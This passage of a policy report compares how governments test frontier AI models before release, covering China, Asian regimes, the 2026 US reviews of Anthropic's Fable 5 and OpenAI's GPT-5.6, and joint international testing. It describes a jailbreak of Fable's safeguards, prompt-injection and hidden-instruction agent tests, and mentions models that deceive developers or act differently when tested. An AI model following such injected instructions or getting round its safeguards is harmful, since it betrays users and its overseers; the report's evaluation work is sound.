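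A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 risks that the tests cover, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in services such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. They also ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They ask at least 300 more that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. This prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025.

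Under these numbers, a chatbot that gave 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions could still pass. That standard may be good enough for a content filter if the worst result is an embarrassing remark about a politician, but it would be far too lenient for questions about pathogens, where one complete and correct answer could be a disaster. The tests are also short exchanges of question and answer, so they would reveal almost nothing about whether Heron could break into a company's network over several hours, or whether it behaved differently when it suspected a test.

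The same technical document mentions longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but only advises companies to pay attention to them. China's government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons at more length. The framework is guidance, and a company can complete its filing without testing for either risk.

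Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance, promising to test their models with red teams and study frontier risks. They did not name a level of danger at which they would stop. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, went further in July 2025 by publishing a framework with "red lines" for dangerous capabilities and warning levels below them. The framework shows that Chinese researchers can do this kind of testing, but no authority requires companies to use the framework.

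If a model tests badly, the Chinese authorities can order the company to correct it, suspend the service or shut it down, and internet companies in China know from experience that the government is willing to do this. These powers cover services for the public in China, but it is less clear how they apply to a company that posts its weights online for foreigners to download, which is how most of the world gets Chinese models. The British committee worries about these models because they are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

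The regulator had accepted 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, so requiring permission has not reduced the field to a small group.

### South Korea, Japan, Singapore and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is the closest thing in Asia to the European rules. It places safety duties on developers whose training computation exceeds 10^26 operations, a threshold set by decree, and who meet some further criteria. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate a violation and order the company to stop or correct it. But the highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. No frontier developer would change its plans to avoid so small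 a fine, so the law's main value for now is that it gives the government risk assessments. South Korea's AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics laboratory, has the expertise to read them.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, encourages companies to cooperate with government policy. It allows the government to investigate when AI harms people's rights, then offer guidance and advice, but not to fine companies or block a model. The Japan AI Safety Institute, which several ministries set up in February 2024 under a government technology agency, publishes guides to evaluation and red-teaming that companies can use voluntarily. If the institute tested Heron and found something alarming, it could warn the developer and the Japanese ministries, but the government would then have to rely on persuasion or other laws. The government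 chose this approach because Japanese ministers worry more about the country's slow adoption of AI than about excessive use of it.

Singapore has no general AI law either, and focuses on making testing easy. Its AI Safety Institute is based at Nanyang Technological University. The government's media and technology regulator publishes voluntary frameworks, including one in January 2026 for AI agents, and supports free testing tools. In a 2025 pilot, it paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. They tested finished applications in places like hospitals and banks, where failures depend heavily on the local setting. This work is useful, and a laboratory in California would be unlikely to do it, but it provides little evidence about whether the underlying model is dangerous. Nobody has to take part, and the organisations decide how much of their results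 to publish.

India briefly tried something close to licensing. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and two weeks later the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels instead. India's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, recommend relying on existing laws for now. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, is a network of universities and research bodies coordinated from a central hub. Its work includes testing for bias and for failures in Indian languages, but it cannot require developers to hand over their models or stop a model's release.

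### Permission, veto or persuasion

Of these seven regimes, China's most resembles licensing because only it makes developers wait for an authority's approval, but it requires them to answer few questions about the dangers that concern supporters of frontier licences. The EU requires testing and can veto a model after release. South Korea requires testing but has hardly any penalty. Britain, Japan, Singapore and India rely on voluntary participation, which for frontier models comes mostly from a few American companies. The United States' system is also formally voluntary, although companies have found it hard to refuse.

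Bargaining power explains much of this pattern. An authority outside the United States and China can usually do no more than keep a model out of its own market, and that threat matters to a developer in proportion to the market's size. The EU, with about 450 million people, is a large enough market for the threat to influence a company. If Singapore refused Heron, the developer would lose little, while Singapore's banks would have to use an older model than their competitors. A small country gains more from a good institute that developers want to work with than from a licence it could not withhold without harming its own businesses.

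The Commission could also demand changes because of a problem that a British or Japanese team had found, but at the moment this would depend on voluntary cooperation. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, but does not require it to. AISI decides with the developer how much of a pre-release test to publish, and China's regulator publishes the names of the services it has accepted but not their test results. A government that wanted to rely on another's measurements of Heron might therefore have difficulty obtaining them.

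| Jurisdiction | Developers covered | Who tests | Is testing compulsory? | Who sees the results | What the authority can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers on the EU market; strictest duties above 10^25 operations or by designation | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators; the Commission or its experts if it has doubts | Yes | The AI Office; the public may see summaries | Require changes, restrict or withdraw the model, fine up to 3% of turnover |
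| Britain | Those that agree to take part | AISI | No | AISI and the developer; AISI publishes some findings | Advise and persuade |
| China | Providers of public services that could influence opinion, whatever their size | The developer or a third party, then the regulator | Yes, mostly for unlawful content | The regulator | Refuse the filing, order changes, suspend the service |
| South Korea | Developers above 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | The developer | Yes | The Ministry of Science and ICT | Order corrections, fine up to 30 million won |
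| Japan | Those that agree to take part | The developer, using official guides, or the institute by agreement | No | The participants | Investigate harm, give guidance |
| Singapore | Those that agree to take part | Specialist companies and the institute | No | The participants, who may publish | Advise and persuade |
| India | Those that agree to take part | The institute's network of universities and research bodies | No | The participants | Advise, or use existing laws |

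## What happened when the United States began approving releases

Most governments can only ask a frontier developer to cooperate with testing. American officials have much more leverage because nearly all the leading developers outside China are in the United States. In the summer of 2026, officials used that leverage on two of these developers. Congress had not passed a licensing law, but the episode is the closest thing to a trial of one. It is also a chance to examine an old objection, that licensing would give too much power to the government or to the companies it approves.

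### From a voluntary order to a recall

After Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview in April, officials argued for weeks about how strict a testing programme should be. President Trump refused to sign one version of an executive order on 21 May. According to PBS, he said America was ahead of China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

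The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", who would get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under a further clause, none of this authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

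The 30 days end when the model goes to the trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long they may have it before the public does. If Heron's developer gave the government 30 days and the partners another 30, the public would wait 60 days. The order also covers only hacking, so if Heron were very bad at breaking into networks but excellent at designing pathogens, it would fall outside the programme.

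On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group working on cyber defence. The American and British governments had helped test Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that American officials had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

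Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department under export-control law. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from both models, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The nonprofit Protect Democracy wrote in its *Complaint* (2026), from a later lawsuit, that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that the government had never used this power to control access to an AI model.

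Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that the government acted because military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might get hold of the models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Officials told Fox Business that this method gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic had dismissed their first calls. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also cites a source close to Anthropic, who said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

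Anthropic described the trick as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Ma (2026) reported that the head of a cybersecurity firm who had seen Amazon's research did not think it was geared towards attacks.

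On this jailbreak, the public evidence favours Anthropic, although the company ran the comparison itself and the government has not published its own. The government's worry was still reasonable, because Anthropic considers Mythos better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and a jailbreak that worked on everything would have given that ability to anyone with access to Fable. Suspending a model for a few days while experts check such a report is defensible. A ban on foreigners is a strange way to do it, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Commerce probably chose export controls because they were the quickest legal tool it had.

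Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again on 26 June. He lifted the controls four days later, and Fable returned on 1 July after 19 days offline.

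Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government evaluators, and a significant amount of computing power. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. "Licence" was the correct legal term, because export controls work through licences. A federal department had imposed the requirement on an AI model ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming AI licensing.

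### OpenAI waits for GPT-5.6

At first it was unclear whether the government had singled out Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought OpenAI's next release showed that it had not. Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

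On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want this process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete attack by itself, which left it below the "Critical" level in OpenAI's own framework. The company conceded that no threshold can anticipate every way people might use a model.

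CAISI did more testing while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days later than Sam Altman had planned. Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that the discussions involved the Commerce and Treasury secretaries, and that Altman did not describe the changes OpenAI made.

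OpenAI said the government had approved its release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official disagreed, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release. The official is probably right about the law. But OpenAI had just seen its main rival, Anthropic, lose its best product in an evening, so it could see the risk of refusing even without a legal requirement. It might have agreed anyway, since it had been discussing the release with officials before Anthropic's models went offline. No company is known to have refused such a request, so there is no way to tell how voluntary the system was.

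In late June, Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional that officials would refuse every request until they had a safety standard. He argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what the requirements were. CAISI was poorly equipped to write any, because officials had fired its new head within days and its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Ball's prediction failed within two weeks, when the government cleared both companies' models before finishing the framework. That was good for the companies, but it means officials approved the models without a standard that outsiders could check.

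### The framework stays secret

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials went through it with invited companies on 4 August, and that staff from the chipmaker Nvidia attended. Uninvited companies did not learn what was in it. One official told reporters that the government was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

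Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the group agrees that governments should test frontier models rigorously, but wants to know how officials decide which models to approve. The group asked for the procedure, the participants, the terms and the legal authority, but not the classified benchmark.

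The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October it withheld the remaining 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that this was despite a September agreement with the group.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of those records. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long. Another 28, nearly all emails, are notices to AI companies about which partners may have a model early. The last, a draft executive order from May, is the only record the government identified as covering its legal authority.

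The government has a good reason to hide the partners' names, since a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would also be a list of targets. It says the names come from confidential customer lists. Its reason for hiding the framework is weaker, because it cites a national security exemption that covers only properly classified information, and in August one of its officials called the framework unclassified. The government may have classified it since then. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

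Secrecy harms safety as well as accountability. Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own reconstruction from about 1,300 agent transcripts. Protect Democracy points out that the people now working on this failure can't tell whether the government's review tests for it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders also don't know whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The answer matters a great deal to British testers.

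The public got one document in October, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities between the White House and leading AI companies. Customers and journalists can hold the companies to public promises, but not to a framework they have never read. However, a joint commitment isn't backed by a statute or interpreted by a judge, and that same month the administration refused to release the framework.

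### California's alternative

California had taken a different approach eight months before the executive order. The state law SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers to disclose how they manage risks but not to get permission before releasing a model. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

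Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois have since passed their own disclosure laws, and Ball would like Congress to make such rules national.

If SB 53 had been the only law in force in June, Anthropic would have published its report, released Fable and kept it online. Amazon's discovery would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident. The definition covers harm that has already happened, thefts and losses of control that injure people, and models that deceive their own developers in dangerous ways, but not a researcher finding a jailbreak.

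That would have been a good outcome for Fable, if Anthropic is right that the jailbreak was minor. The same outcome could have been disastrous with a dangerous jailbreak, because California could only have penalised the company for breaking its own published framework. Giving officials so little power is also the main reason disclosure laws are hard to abuse.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | A release under SB 53 alone |
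|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for government action | Export-control order | Request from two White House offices | State statute |
| Criteria that outsiders could read | None | None | The statute and the developer's framework |
| Effect on public access | 19 days offline | 13 days' delay | None |
| What the public learned | Anthropic's account of the jailbreak | That OpenAI had made "many changes" | The framework and a report on the model |

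### Favouritism

Critics object that unpublished criteria let officials help their friends and punish their enemies without anyone noticing. Adam Conner gives two examples in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Or the president could hold back one company's model and approve that of a competitor, perhaps one in which his family had invested.

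Conner presents both as hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that either has happened. But the partner list is secret, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

Anthropic had particular reason to suspect retaliation. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Conner describes a legal and political fight that began in February and reached the federal courts.

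The government also delayed OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days, so revenge alone does not easily explain the June events. It treated Anthropic more harshly, with a ninety-minute order instead of a request. That might be because Fable was already in public use and GPT-5.6 was not, because of OpenAI's earlier contact with officials, or because of a grudge. Two cases are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

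Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on the first measure. If Commerce had to publish such scores before it recalled a model, outsiders could much more easily check whether it treated rival companies alike. But companies would be writing the standard by which the government judges them, and Anthropic proposed the scale just after a dispute in which it would have helped Anthropic's case.

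### Established companies and newcomers

Another old complaint is that licensing protects existing licence holders. A delay, as well as a refusal, can be the "act of exclusion" that Brookings warns of. If a developer has four months to earn back most of a model's cost before competitors catch up, OpenAI lost about a tenth of that time to the delay.

A large company can absorb such a loss. Anthropic kept selling all its other models while Fable was offline. A newcomer whose only product was Heron would have had nothing to sell for 19 days, and might not have had experts to station in Washington or spare computing power to offer the government. Altman told CNBC that the next release should go much more smoothly because OpenAI now understood the process. That experience gives OpenAI an advantage over a newcomer, which has never been through the process and cannot read the rules.

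Supporters of licensing reply that very few companies reach the frontier anyway, and that one with a billion dollars to spend on training can afford a compliance department. This is a good answer to worries about paperwork but a weaker one to worries about secrecy, because even a rich newcomer cannot comply with rules it is not allowed to see.

In the short run, the American reviews hurt the leading companies. Officials held back the two most capable new models because of their capability, while companies with weaker models, including Chinese developers of open models, kept selling theirs. A threshold based on capability puts the companies that are ahead at a disadvantage. It would protect established companies only if the process became so expensive or so dependent on personal contacts that challengers could not get through it. Two reviews in one summer are too few to show whether that would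 happen.

### Who gets the best models first

Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, made the broadest version of the argument about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard compared AI models to general-purpose computers, which nobody can make safe for every use. A government that wants to prevent all misuse therefore has to limit full access, and the people who keep it gain power over everyone else. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and leave development open. Ball shares the worry but thinks the catastrophic risks are serious and that the administration was right to want something done about them. The groups with early access will mostly be those that already have economic and political power, including the federal government.

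For 13 days, about 20 companies had GPT-5.6 as trusted partners and their competitors did not. Early access is sensible because it lets a bank or power company find and repair its own weaknesses before criminals get the same tool. A bank outside the group is no worse protected than before, as long as attackers don't have the model either. However, Protect Democracy notes that independent and open-source developers seem to have no way to become partners, even though large companies run a lot of the software these developers write.

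This matters more the longer the head start lasts. In two weeks, a partner can patch some software, but in six months it could also redesign its products, win its rivals' customers and learn to do things that nobody outside the group knows are possible. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last, which is therefore a more serious flaw than the 30-day review that has had most of the attention.

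The government's own access deserves more scrutiny than it has had. The NSA's director decides which models the programme covers, and the NSA breaks into foreign computers as part of its job. Under the order, the government may have the best hacking models for up to 30 days before any outside partner. The order calls for rules on how the government uses a model then, but those rules would be in the secret framework. An agency that wants to use Heron as a weapon could reach a different conclusion about when to release it than an agency that tests it to protect the public.

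A licence created by Congress would not automatically remove this problem, because any authority that tests models before release sees them first. But Congress could give the testing to a body with no offensive mission, forbid it to use the models for anything but testing, and have an inspector check that it complies.

### Free speech and the burden of proof

American law limits the government's power to require permission to publish. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, or censorship before publication, and software has had some protection since the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption programs. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish such a program, sued, and a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not get a prompt decision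 from a judge. The ruling is not a binding precedent, because the court later withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in the meantime.

The same two objections apply to the June order, but an AI model is a harder case. Programmers can read an encryption program and discuss the ideas in it, but nobody can read model weights that way. Courts have also allowed some restrictions on what code does, as distinct from what it expresses. In 2001 another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. A government lawyer would say the Fable order was about breaking into computers and had nothing to do with expression.

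In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Mowshowitz quotes Ball's prediction that the courts would eventually settle the matter. Ball expects a hard fight because of the national security issues, but thinks it should matter that the technology is a large *language* model. That is partly why Ball would regulate frontier companies and not their models. Inspecting a company's security or internal controls raises far fewer questions about speech than banning it from publishing its model.

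If judges did treat a model's release as speech, the burden of proof would be the greatest difficulty for licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to prove that a film was unprotected, decide within a short fixed time and get a prompt ruling from a court. Most critics of the American system would welcome the deadline and the court ruling. But *Freedman* would make the government prove that Heron is dangerous, rather than making its developer prove that it is safe, as supporters of licensing want. Amodei's veto would meet that requirement more easily than a strict licence would.

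Free-speech law is most useful against a different abuse, in which officials secretly demand political changes to a model as a condition of release. Conner worries that this could happen, and the administration has issued an order against "woke AI". Such a demand would almost certainly be unconstitutional, but a judge would rule on it only if someone sued, and a developer losing money every day might prefer to make the change and keep quiet. OpenAI's "many changes" may all have been sensible security work, but nobody has published them, so there is no way to check.

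### What a law could fix

The companies and their critics want fairly similar things from Congress. In June, Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe releases if a statute made the process transparent, fair, clear and technically grounded. Altman wants a process that is "understandable, fair and quick". Conner would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

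Conner describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both before Congress, as early attempts at some of this. Based on the public evidence, Fable would not have met the FRONTIER Act's test of an imminent catastrophic risk, since much weaker models could do the same things. The Secretary would have a stronger argument that an agent like the one that broke into Hugging Face met the test, although there would still be plenty of room to dispute whether the risk was imminent.

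If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act but left export controls alone, a Secretary who could not prove imminent catastrophe could still send another letter like the one in June. Export-control decisions are also largely exempt from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies in court. Conner proposes applying the safeguards to any restriction on a model "regardless of the authority used", which would do more to prevent a repeat of June than any new licensing procedure.

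Judicial review would also have to be fast. Anthropic's dispute over the blacklist began in February and was still going on in August, long enough for a frontier model to go from the best in the world to second-rate. A judge would have to hear the case within days and be able to see the classified evidence. Even then, many judges would hesitate to overrule officials who said national security was at stake.

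The American case is a poor test of licensing by law. Officials improvised the process in about two months, without a statute and with an agency in disarray, and one of the two companies was already fighting the government in court. The lack of a law designed for the purpose caused much of what went wrong, including the missing criteria and the mismatch between a jailbreak and a ban on foreigners. Supporters of licensing can fairly say that nobody has tried their proposal. They should be more worried by how little the disclaimer in the executive order achieved. A government that ignored one limit on its power might also ignore the limits in a licensing statute, unless the courts enforced them.

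Opponents of licensing could once argue that without a licensing law, companies would release models when they chose. That argument has been weaker since June 2026, because the realistic alternative to a statute is now an unwritten system run by whoever is in office. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut safety efforts worldwide.

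The episode also weakens the practical argument that licensing would be too slow. Drug approval takes years, but the American government resolved its objections to two frontier models in 13 and 19 days. To do so, cabinet secretaries, including the Treasury Secretary, negotiated in person, and both companies sent experts to Washington. A permanent agency would have to work as quickly on every covered model, and it could not count on cabinet secretaries to help.

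## Whether joint international testing produces better evidence

Supporters of broad participation expect many testers to find dangers that one country's testers would miss. The best evidence comes from three joint testing exercises run by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The results support part of the claim, showing that a second team can catch the first team's mistakes and that native speakers notice unsafe answers that an automated grader accepts. But the Network has never had several institutes search the same model for flaws independently, so nobody knows how much more ten red teams would find than one.

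### The Network and its change of name

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Germany and Italy were potential members because they had signed the Seoul statement, but neither joined at the start. The ten founders are still the only members.

The International Network's members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from the American standards agency NIST, lists their four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and including more countries.

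In 2025 Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. That July the Network's members discussed doing the same for the Network, but some objected, according to the head of the South Korean institute in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025). By the time they met in San Diego in December, the members had agreed on the current name. Britain became the Network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

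The Network's members don't all want the same things from it. The American institute takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Measurements can be sound whatever the motive, but that language won't help the Network persuade outsiders that its standards are neutral.

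| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Safeguards against five kinds of harm | Agents: leaks and fraud; hacking |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two for leaks and fraud, two for hacking, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |
| Size | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 translated prompts | 156 tasks in each language; 119 hacking tasks |
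| Who ran the tests | The United States, Britain and Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Singapore for leaks and fraud; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking |
| Grading | Comparison with known answers | An AI model, then people | Two AI models and people; for hacking, whether the agent found a hidden string |

### Three scores for one model

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. They chose easy public tests mainly to compare their methods rather than to learn about the model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that, on a set of school maths problems, the American institute measured a score of 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. All three had given the model eight worked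 examples and asked it to reason step by step.

The teams exchanged code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how much text they let the model write and how their programs extracted the final answer. If a model reaches the length limit before it finishes, or writes "$1,250" when the program accepts only "1250", a correct solution can be marked wrong. After the teams fixed these details, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

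Singapore might have noticed the problem even working alone, because other people had published scores on this well-known test. But nobody publishes scores on a secret test of whether a model can help build a pathogen, so comparing results with a second team may be the only way to discover that a bug has made the model look harmless.

The teams also got different scores out of 100 on a reading test: 82.7 for the Americans, 77.5 for the Singaporeans and 73.3 for the British. This time the difference came from method rather than error, as the Americans had asked the model to reason first and had spent longer refining their instructions. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the highest score is usually the most informative, since a determined criminal would refine the instructions too. More teams make more attempts to find out what a model can do, although one well-funded team could also try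 many sets of instructions.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, and six other members took part. The United States did not take part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes translated jailbreak attempts and prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property into nine languages, then gave them to two open-weight models. An AI model graded the answers. Speakers of each language then graded them again, and the human grades took precedence.

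*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models handled only about half the jailbreak attempts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

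The Japanese results are the most detailed. One test gave each model 400 prompts. For the first model, the automated grader marked 41 answers as unacceptable. Japanese annotators agreed with all 41 and found another 40 that the grader had passed, so the model's failure rate was about 20%, twice the grader's figure. For the second model, the grader caught 11 of the 30 answers that people rejected. The grader never rejected an answer that people accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer.

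Many of these errors occurred when the model gave a warning and then helped anyway, a pattern the institutes saw across languages. In one example, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage, and advised consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted this answer because it was factual and came with a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test. Some people would agree with the grader here, but a grader that treats any warning as sufficient would also pass much worse answers.

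The Japanese institute also tried 251 prompt injections, which are instructions designed to make a model ignore its rules and, for example, reveal a password. Against the first model, 63.7% worked in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the second, 33% worked in Japanese and 23% in English.

An American team that tested only in English would have missed most of this. If it had translated the prompts by machine and relied on the automated grader, it would probably have noticed the injection problem but, without people who could read Japanese, counted only about half of the first model's unacceptable answers.

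It did not necessarily need the Japanese government. Canada's institute handled Cantonese and Farsi, although neither Hong Kong nor Iran belongs to the Network. Its Farsi speaker noticed that a model had refused to reveal defence secrets but then recommended sending such information through a messaging app popular with Farsi speakers, such as Telegram. The automated grader had passed the answer. This finding supports using multilingual testers, whom a developer could hire, more than it supports using testers from several countries.

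Differences in local law are a stronger reason to involve other countries. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poetry, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so there would have been no infringement there. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each culture instead of translating them.

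The figures are only indicative, because most languages had few annotators and the published results come from a single run per language. The Japanese annotators could see the automated grade before giving their own, which might have made them agree with it more often. Annotators also disagreed with each other when a model gave similar answers about disabling copyright protection in English and French. The French annotator found the detail usable and the English one did not. Even so, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

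### Agents that fail to do harm

The third exercise tested agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Nine members took part, again without the United States. In the part on leaks and fraud, some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. A third type tested whether the agent would make a careless mistake, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, some involving phishing and impersonation. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could not cause real harm.

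*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the other 23%. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools, so the second model's 77% failure rate does not measure how often it was dangerous. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because of such execution failures. A single score that combines incompetence with danger is of little use to a regulator, who would respond to the two very differently.

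The Farsi scores could be misleading on their own. In the tasks about sensitive information, the weaker model scored eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English, which would suggest that its safeguards worked better in Farsi. The Canadian team read the transcripts and found many cases in which an agent started the harmful task but could not finish it because it was worse at using tools in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

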